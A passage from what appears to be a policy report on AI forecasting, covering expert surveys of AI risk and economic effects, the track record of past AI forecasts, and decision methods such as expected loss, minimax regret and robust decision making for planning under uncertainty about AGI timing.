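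Experiments can settle questions about individual steps in a risk model. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped novices do laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after forecasters saw the results. The forecasters saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so some of the convergence may have been imitation.

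*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered far more risks in less depth. It reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, run with 272 experts between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual" and again assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

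The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. With mitigations, they gave only five risks a chance above 10%, but still gave all 24 at least 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
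|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

These figures are easy to misinterpret. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. In 2025, people in the United States alone reported nearly $21 billion in cyber-enabled crime losses to the FBI, and five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion without any single disaster. The figures are also means, so the most worried experts can raise them considerably. Many of the experts had nominated themselves, and all of them rated risks in their own specialities.

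Readers also can't combine the 24 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the risks depend on each other. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if a single event would trigger all 18.

The biological study is more useful for choosing a safeguard because it specifies the measures. "Pragmatic" efforts could mean anything from voluntary testing to strict licensing, and each expert may have imagined a different package. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore shows that the experts think the danger can be reduced, but an official cannot use it as an estimate of how effective any particular law would be. The risks that fell most were also among the highest to begin with, so they had the most room to fall.

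### What experts expect faster progress to change

The pace of AI progress is outside most officials' control, but it may determine which policies they need. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and other groups to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios resemble those in LEAP's first round. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

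The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, so the 3.5% forecast means that economists expect slow adoption by firms or other obstacles to limit its effect. AI company staff and policy specialists expected 5.3% in the same scenario. The economists also forecast that 55% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with 59.2% after slow progress. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that difference is roughly 11 million workers.

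#### Pace or effect?

Economists might disagree about growth because they expect AI to progress at different speeds, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. To separate these two sources of disagreement, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and divided the total variance into four parts. The results for growth up to 2030 were as follows.

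| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

Disagreement about effects was therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about pace. The raw answers help explain why. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between about 7% and 20%, a gap of 13 percentage points. Since rapid progress would add roughly one percentage point to growth, that gap changes an overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. But when the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

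The method probably understates disagreement about pace. The team combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement over which of those two will happen counted as disagreement about effects. The economists differed substantially on this, with the middle half giving slow progress probabilities from 17% to 60%. Economists may also have imagined different AI when they read the same description. The team acknowledges this but thinks it mattered little, because the written reasons showed a fairly consistent understanding of the scenarios.

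The result is useful to a labour ministry even if the true ratio is much smaller than 50. Studies of how fast firms adopt AI, and what happens to their staff, would do more to resolve these economists' disagreements than asking more machine-learning researchers when AGI will arrive, which would leave most of them unsettled.

#### Catastrophic risk

LEAP applied the same approach to catastrophes in its ninth round, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave the following probabilities that AI would cause one.

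| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts who expected rapid progress to be more dangerous mostly argued that it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed so many people. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

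The round also covered much smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, while superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Estimates of AI "catastrophe" and "major harm" can differ by a factor of ten or more just because their thresholds differ, so officials should always check the definitions before comparing them.

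Most of these forecasts will take decades to check, but the panel's cybercrime forecasts can be checked sooner. The median expert predicted that in 2031 Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI if AI progress was slow, and $70 billion if it was rapid. Comparing these forecasts with the losses actually reported will be a modest test of whether the experts understand how AI capability leads to harm.

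METR's pilot study covered a still faster possibility, the automation of AI research. With eight specialists and ten superforecasters, the study was large enough to test whether people understood the questions and to collect their reasons, but too small for precise estimates. Even if the eight specialists were a random sample of their field, the range from their second-lowest to second-highest answer would contain the field's median only 93% of the time, and the range from the third-lowest to the third-highest would contain it 71% of the time.

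### Why conditional answers suit policy

An official who disagrees with the experts about the pace of AI can still use their conditional forecasts. Suppose the official accepts LEAP's figures for 2100, which put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. For simplicity, the official treats any progress that isn't rapid as slow. If the official gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the overall probability of a catastrophe is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If later evidence raises that 20% to 50%, the official can recalculate the overall probability as 6% without another elicitation.

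Conditional answers also let a government prepare a response before it needs one. For example, it could decide now to require screening of DNA orders once AI reaches a stated score on a virology test. Unlike an overall probability of an epidemic, the experts' conditional estimates help show which score should trigger the law, and officials will know when a model has reached it.

### Why they do not show what a policy would cause

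A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome in the futures where a policy exists. Those futures may differ from futures without it in ways the policy didn't cause. Governments tend to pass safety laws when they are alarmed, so learning that a law has passed can be evidence that the danger was high.

Suppose a law on DNA screening would halve the risk of an epidemic in any circumstances. Suppose also that the next decade has a 20% chance of being dangerous, with AI making pathogens much easier to produce, and an 80% chance of being calm.

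| | Dangerous decade | Calm decade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government passes the law | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an epidemic without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of an epidemic with the law | 5% | 0.5% |

The decade is dangerous in two-thirds of the futures where the law passes and in about one in twenty of those where it doesn't. A well-informed expert would therefore give a 3.5% chance of an epidemic if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't. Both answers are correct, but an official who treated the difference as the law's effect would conclude that screening more than doubles the risk.

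The same problem affects the comparisons between slow and rapid progress. Karger and colleagues caution that the two futures are likely to differ in more than AI's abilities, so the gap of 11 million workers does not isolate AI's effect. In LEAP, a future with rapid progress may also have weak regulation or an arms race, either of which would be dangerous at any pace. The fivefold difference in risk by 2100 therefore does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth, especially if the policy that slowed it had side effects.

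Organisers can reduce the problem by telling the experts why the policy exists. For instance, they might ask the experts to imagine that a court imposes the screening law for reasons unrelated to biological risk, with everything else unchanged. They can also ask about the law separately for a dangerous decade and a calm one. In the example above, the answers would show that the law halves the risk in both.

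In another part of their survey, Karger and colleagues asked directly for the effect of six policies, each considered in isolation and regardless of the political conditions that might lead to it. The median economist expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a sales tax, to leave growth in 2030 unchanged and to lower the share of adults in the labour force by two percentage points. This is an estimate of cause and effect, but it is still a judgement. Nobody can score the forecast if no government adopts the policy, and if one does, nobody will observe what would have happened without it. Where a policy can be tried on a small scale first, a randomised trial provides better evidence than any expert panel.

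## How well expert forecasts of AI have done

Enough AI forecasts have reached their target dates since 2024 to give a rough idea of their accuracy. Most groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests. They overestimated some of its effects on the economy and society and underestimated others.

### Performance on tests

In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast AI's scores on three benchmarks and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes.

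| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the four errors may share a cause. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. If one cause, such as unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, produced all four, that chance could have been as high as 2.3%.

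The volunteers in AI Digest's 2025 online survey, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, did better. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
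| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. Several weeks after the survey opened, the organisers updated the figures they showed respondents. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

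LEAP's invited experts greatly underestimated progress on a programming benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%, but the panellists were forecasting the published score, which they underestimated. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who writes about AI, puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone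 underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% that September.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, are harder to score. In spring 2026, LEAP's median forecasts for the end of the year, at 80% success, were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. A model had already reached just over three hours by May. METR then warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and listed several newer models it had not measured. In November, METR released a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on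 Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, ran into the same problem. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 60% credible interval of 15 to 40 hours. A model released in February scored about 12 hours, up from about five. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes her whole original range and is too wide to distinguish a good forecast from a moderately bad one.

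The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems (VentureBeat, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*). In the December 2024 edition, the median answer was about 2054 (Todd). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize Problem (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

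A 50% date in the 2050s leaves some chance of a solution in 2026, so the early result does not by itself refute the survey. LEAP's 2025 forecasts are easier to judge because they gave probabilities for fixed dates. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues, but only a 20% chance by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The 2030 forecast has a Brier score of 0.64. The experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them put the 2040 probability at 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

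### Revenue, adoption and social effects

Most groups were also too slow on AI companies' revenue and on the use of AI at work, but not on its wider effects.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey volunteers) | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
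| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey volunteers) | About 0.6% | Too high |
| Effects on GDP and employment by October 2026 | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large | About right |

The revenue figures are annualised, which means they project a company's current rate of sales over a full year. The 2025 survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

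The same respondents estimated whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that AI could meaningfully help non-experts make such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as if respondents had answered 50% each time. The ratings describe what a model could help someone do rather than harm that has occurred, so these forecasts belong with those about capabilities rather than social effects.

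The pattern was different in an earlier Metaculus tournament. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. An official therefore can't apply one correction to every AI forecast. Doubling a panel's forecast of AI companies' revenue would have made it more accurate in 2025, but doubling its forecast of public concern would have increased the error.

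### Whether company leaders did better

Todd found that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In Todd's view, reading a company leader's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked well. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy".

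AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record for prominent predictions. Of the 11 it lists, five had come due by September 2026, and only one of those, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's forecast that it would write 90% of code that year.

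These verdicts differ partly because the two lists score predictions differently. A prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the Ledger but nearly right by Todd's rule. The Ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and goes back to a claim about radiologists that was due in 2021. Todd covered only 18 months, during which progress was fast, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would have looked good. Neither list is a random sample of what company leaders have said. To find out whether leaders forecast better, organisers would have to ask them and other experts the same questions in advance and score every answer.

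### How far the survey dates have moved

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers in several different years about when machines will be able to do all human work. Grace and colleagues report the following dates by which researchers gave this a 50% chance.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI doing all tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Forecasts for individual tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. These results are less inconsistent than they look, because a small change to a near date can be a large share of the remaining wait. If forecasters in 2022 expected a task to be achieved in 2030, and a year later expected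 it in 2029, the wait fell from eight years to six, or by a quarter. The waits for all tasks and all occupations each fell by about a third.

Part of any change between surveys comes from who answers and how analysts process the answers. A 2019 survey asked both new respondents and some of those from 2016 about human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a combined date of 2060 for the new respondents, while the date for those asked again moved from 2062 to 2076. The same paper gives 2058 as the date from the full 2016 survey, but Grace and colleagues give 2061. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. A shift of two or three years may therefore not reflect a change in opinion, but the 13-year shift is too large to dismiss in this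 way. Grace and colleagues found it statistically significant among respondents who had named years for set probabilities.

#### What a large shift implies about earlier intervals

A consistent forecaster's range has to allow for future news. The variance of today's distribution equals the variance the forecaster expects to remain after the news, plus the variance of the change the news will cause in the average. If an expert's 90% interval for AGI is 2035 to 2045, and the distribution is a bell curve, its standard deviation is about three years. If the central date then moves by 13 years in one year, it has moved by more than four standard deviations. That should almost never happen, so the original interval was almost certainly too narrow.

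The combined 2022 forecast passes this test. It gave a 10% chance of AI arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, so it already allowed for arrival decades before 2060, and a 13-year shift in the 50% date was no great surprise. The forecast would have misled only people who planned around 2060 itself or around the narrow confidence interval that analysts put on it. That interval shows how much the date might differ if other researchers had answered on the same day, but doesn't cover what all researchers might learn in the following year.

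A recent forecast by the AI Futures Project did worse. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported that the forecasters' dates had changed little and that they felt somewhat more confident. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the probability of a speed-up at least that large below 4%. All of them now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. METR considered any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, so the surprise may turn out smaller than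 it looks. Still, the forecast should have had a wider range from the start, because a single report overturned it within three months.

LEAP provides better evidence on changes of mind because it asks the same people again. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. About three-quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The tests had surprised these panellists much more than the tests had changed their views about AI's eventual importance.

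### Should experts now move their dates earlier?

Experts have not consistently underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, judged the experts' overall view of progress "just right". A panel that had always predicted progress too slowly would have good reason to correct for that, and a forecaster who knows that next year's estimate will be earlier should adopt the earlier date now. But experts who have already made such corrections would overshoot if they made them again. Todd, for example, had corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025, giving too little weight to the recent faster trend and treating test scores as if they rose by equal steps rather than equal multiples, and Todd's later forecasts were more accurate.

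Early reviews also exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Suppose a panel gives 2035 as its median date for each of 20 milestones, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. By 2028, three milestones have been reached. All three came before the median date, and none can yet have come after it, so a review of the settled questions would find that the panel's dates were too late every time. LEAP's LiveCodeBench forecast for 2030 has this problem, because a score above the forecast counts immediately, but a shortfall can't be confirmed until 2030. Forecasts for a date that has passed, such as those in the 2025 survey, avoid it. Four of the five benchmark results in that survey were above the median forecast, two of them only barely.

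The main difficulty is that the arrival of AGI depends on more than benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Recent tests of open-ended work give this view some support. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the task lengths implied by METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times the lengths that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work.

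An expert can weigh both kinds of evidence by considering how likely each would be if different views of AI were true. In this invented example, the expert starts with equal confidence in three views.

| View | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Chance that AI beats benchmark forecasts | Chance that AI still does poorly at open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is fast everywhere | 80% | 80% | 30% |
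| It is fast on tests but slow in real work | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| It is slow everywhere | 5% | 20% | 80% |

The expert's initial probability of AGI by 2035 is the average, 35%. After AI beats the benchmark forecasts, the probability rises to 45%, because the third view has become less likely. If the expert then learns that AI still does poorly at open-ended work, the probability falls to 32%. Experts who start with other views would get different answers, and some should change their forecast dates substantially. For example, anyone who expected AGI to come late because they thought AI could not solve famous mathematical problems no longer has that reason.

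### Near-term accuracy and views on long-term risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly designed to find out whether the best short-term forecasters hold a particular view of long-term risk. The organisers scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled and found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

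This is weak evidence that forecasters' accuracy and their extinction estimates are unrelated. With 169 participants, only correlations above about 0.15 would be statistically significant. Luck can also make a real correlation look smaller. If it caused 70% of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2. In addition, most of the settled questions were not about AI. But the scores still don't help an official decide whose extinction estimate to believe, because accurate forecasters held widely different views.

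The domain experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on the AI benchmarks and less accurate on climate technology. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' better results on the AI benchmarks may not be a reason to trust them more on AI risk.

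The tournament's results are more useful for choosing a forecasting method than for choosing which forecasters to trust. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It still did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Officials who commission a forecast of AI performance should therefore calculate the trend first and ask the experts to explain any departure from it.

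More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Does faster progress mean that the risk is underestimated?

The danger from AI depends on what it can do, how people use it and how well safeguards work. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. The record contains almost nothing on their forecasts of use or safeguards, so it cannot show whether the extinction estimates are too low.

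Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score over a few years. In the tournament, an algorithm that assumed nothing would change did well partly because the unlikely events in the questions did not happen. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 2% chance to each of 20 independent disasters. There is a 67% chance that none will happen, in which case the forecaster will score worse than an algorithm that ruled them all out. This would not show that the forecaster exaggerated the risks.

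AI researchers as a group have not treated faster progress as a reason for greater alarm. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, according to Grace and colleagues. The two samples contained different people, and the researchers may have had other reasons to feel reassured.

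LEAP's experts think rapid progress is more dangerous than slow progress. To be consistent, an expert who now considers rapid progress more likely, and has learned nothing reassuring about safeguards, should raise their estimate of the risk. How far to raise it depends on the expert's estimates of the risk at each speed of progress, and no outcome has yet tested those estimates.

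## Turning estimates into a decision under deep uncertainty

Officials usually have to act before the experts' forecasts can be checked against events. They need more than the median date for AGI to plan with, because they can't tell from a median how likely a much earlier or later date is, or how serious the consequences of each would be for a government that had planned for neither.

Britain's pandemic planning shows the danger of preparing for a single likely case. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, so they worked badly against COVID-19.

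Preparing too late is also unlikely to do the same amount of harm as preparing too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under researchers' direction, gives arguments for and against early preparation. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and the government is unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If the government prepares early and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, the staff it trained to test AI will still have been useful. But money spent on a distant possibility can't go to present problems. Premature rules may favour large companies, hamper the use of AI for defence and deter research, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. The review adds that almost any precaution looks justified if its supporters need only point to a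 possible catastrophe.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A government must choose how to prepare for AGI, which could arrive early (by 2035), in a middle period (2036 to 2050) or late (after 2050, or never). It can wait until AGI is clearly close. It can prepare in stages, by hiring people to test AI systems and drafting emergency laws now, then expanding the programme if progress is fast. Or it can prepare fully now. The losses, in billions of pounds, include the cost of preparing and the harm that preparation fails to prevent.

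| Policy | Early arrival | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Staged preparation | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Full preparation now | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Full preparation does badly if AGI is late, because much of what the government bought will be out of date before anyone needs it.

Two experts advise the government. Maya gives early, middle and late arrival probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The first two add up to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which matches the chance implied by the median answers of LEAP's experts in spring 2026. Leo gives 50%, 30% and 20%, which is close to the view of the AI safety leaders whose median date was 2033. To find the expected loss of a policy, an analyst multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. With Maya's probabilities, the expected loss of staged preparation is 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 15.5.

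| Policy | Expected loss on Maya's probabilities | On Leo's |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 25 | 63 |
| Staged preparation | 15.5 | 31.5 |
| Full preparation now | 32 | 24 |

On Maya's probabilities, waiting has an expected loss of £25 billion, compared with £15.5 billion for staged preparation. An official who planned for her median date, which falls after 2050, would still wait, because waiting costs least if AGI is late. Early arrival is the least likely outcome in her forecast, but it accounts for £10 billion of the expected loss from waiting.

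Experts with the same median can also have reason to choose different policies. Suppose two experts both have a median in the middle period. One gives the three periods probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and should prefer staged preparation, which has an expected loss of 18, against 22 for full preparation. The other gives 40%, 30% and 30%, and should prefer full preparation, with a loss of 26 against 27.5 for staged preparation.

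### When the experts' disagreement matters

Maya and Leo both give the middle period 30%, so the choice between them depends on how they divide the other 70%. If p is the probability of early arrival, the expected losses are

staged preparation: 50p + 4.5 + 10(0.7 − p) = 40p + 11.5

full preparation: 20p + 6 + 40(0.7 − p) = 34 − 20p.

Full and staged preparation are equally good when p is 37.5%, the break-even probability for choosing between them. Full preparation is better when p is higher, and staged preparation when it is lower. Waiting is never best if arrival in the middle period has a 30% chance. If that chance can also vary, waiting can be best only when late arrival is more than 83% likely.

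If one expert puts the probability of early arrival at 5% and another puts it at 35%, both should recommend staged preparation, so the government doesn't need to settle their disagreement. Experts at 35% and 40% should recommend different policies, but at either probability the worse policy costs only £1.5 billion more than the better one.

Maya and Leo are on opposite sides of the line and far from it, so acting on the wrong person's probabilities would be expensive. If the government prepares fully and Maya's probabilities are right, its expected loss is £16.5 billion higher than necessary. If it prepares in stages and Leo's are right, the excess is £7.5 billion. An official who thinks one of them is right should choose full preparation only if at least 69% confident that it is Leo.

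### One set of probabilities or several

A government that trusts one set of probabilities would naturally choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, but under deep uncertainty it has no such set. If it pools Maya's and Leo's probabilities with equal weights, it will choose staged preparation, and if it gives Leo 70% of the weight, it will choose full preparation. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI that could justify either weighting, so whoever sets the weights is in effect choosing the policy.

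The government can instead keep both sets of probabilities and calculate each policy's expected loss under each set. Waiting has a higher expected loss than staged preparation on both Maya's and Leo's figures, and therefore on any weighted average of the two, so the government can reject waiting without deciding who is right. To choose between the remaining policies, it could compare the higher of each policy's two expected losses. That is 31.5 for staged preparation and 32 for full preparation, so staged preparation is slightly better by this measure.

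This rule's weakness is that the most extreme expert can decide the result. If the panel gains a member who gives early arrival 55% and late arrival 15%, the worst expected loss of staged preparation rises to 33.5 while that of full preparation stays at 32, so the rule now favours full preparation because of one appointment. The organisers can exclude views they consider unreasonable, but they then have to judge which experts are credible, and avoiding that judgement was the reason for keeping the probabilities separate.

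### Minimax regret

A government can also choose without any probabilities, by comparing the regret of each policy. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for the future that occurs. If AGI arrives early, the best policy is full preparation, with a loss of 20. Waiting has a loss of 100, so its regret is 80.

| Policy | Early arrival | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
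| Wait | 80 | 25 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged preparation | 30 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Full preparation now | 0 | 5 | 35 | 35 |

The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, here staged preparation. The rule suits officials who will have to defend their choice afterwards, because it limits how much worse that choice can turn out than the best alternative. It also gives early arrival the same weight whether its probability is 50% or one in a million.

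The choice can also depend on an option that nobody wants, which is harder to excuse. Suppose an adviser adds a crash programme, with losses of 5 if AGI is early, 60 in the middle period and 90 if it is late. The programme has a higher expected loss than staged preparation on both Maya's and Leo's figures, and its largest regret is 85, so no official would choose it. But adding it reduces the lowest possible loss under early arrival from 20 to 5. This raises the largest regret of staged preparation to 45, while that of full preparation remains 35, so the rule selects full preparation. An adviser who wanted full preparation could therefore get it selected by adding a programme that no official would choose.

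### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method from RAND, starts with a proposed plan and searches for the conditions in which it would fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is better decisions rather than better predictions, and warns that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. RAND has used the method in planning for water supply, energy and coastal protection.

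1. Decision structuring: officials and other interested people list their goals, the available policies and the things they are unsure about.
2. Case generation: analysts use computer models to calculate how each policy does in a large number of possible futures.
3. Scenario discovery: the analysts look for what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Trade-off analysis: officials compare the policies and decide whether removing a weakness is worth the cost.

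The group repeats the steps until it settles on a plan that does tolerably well across the whole range.

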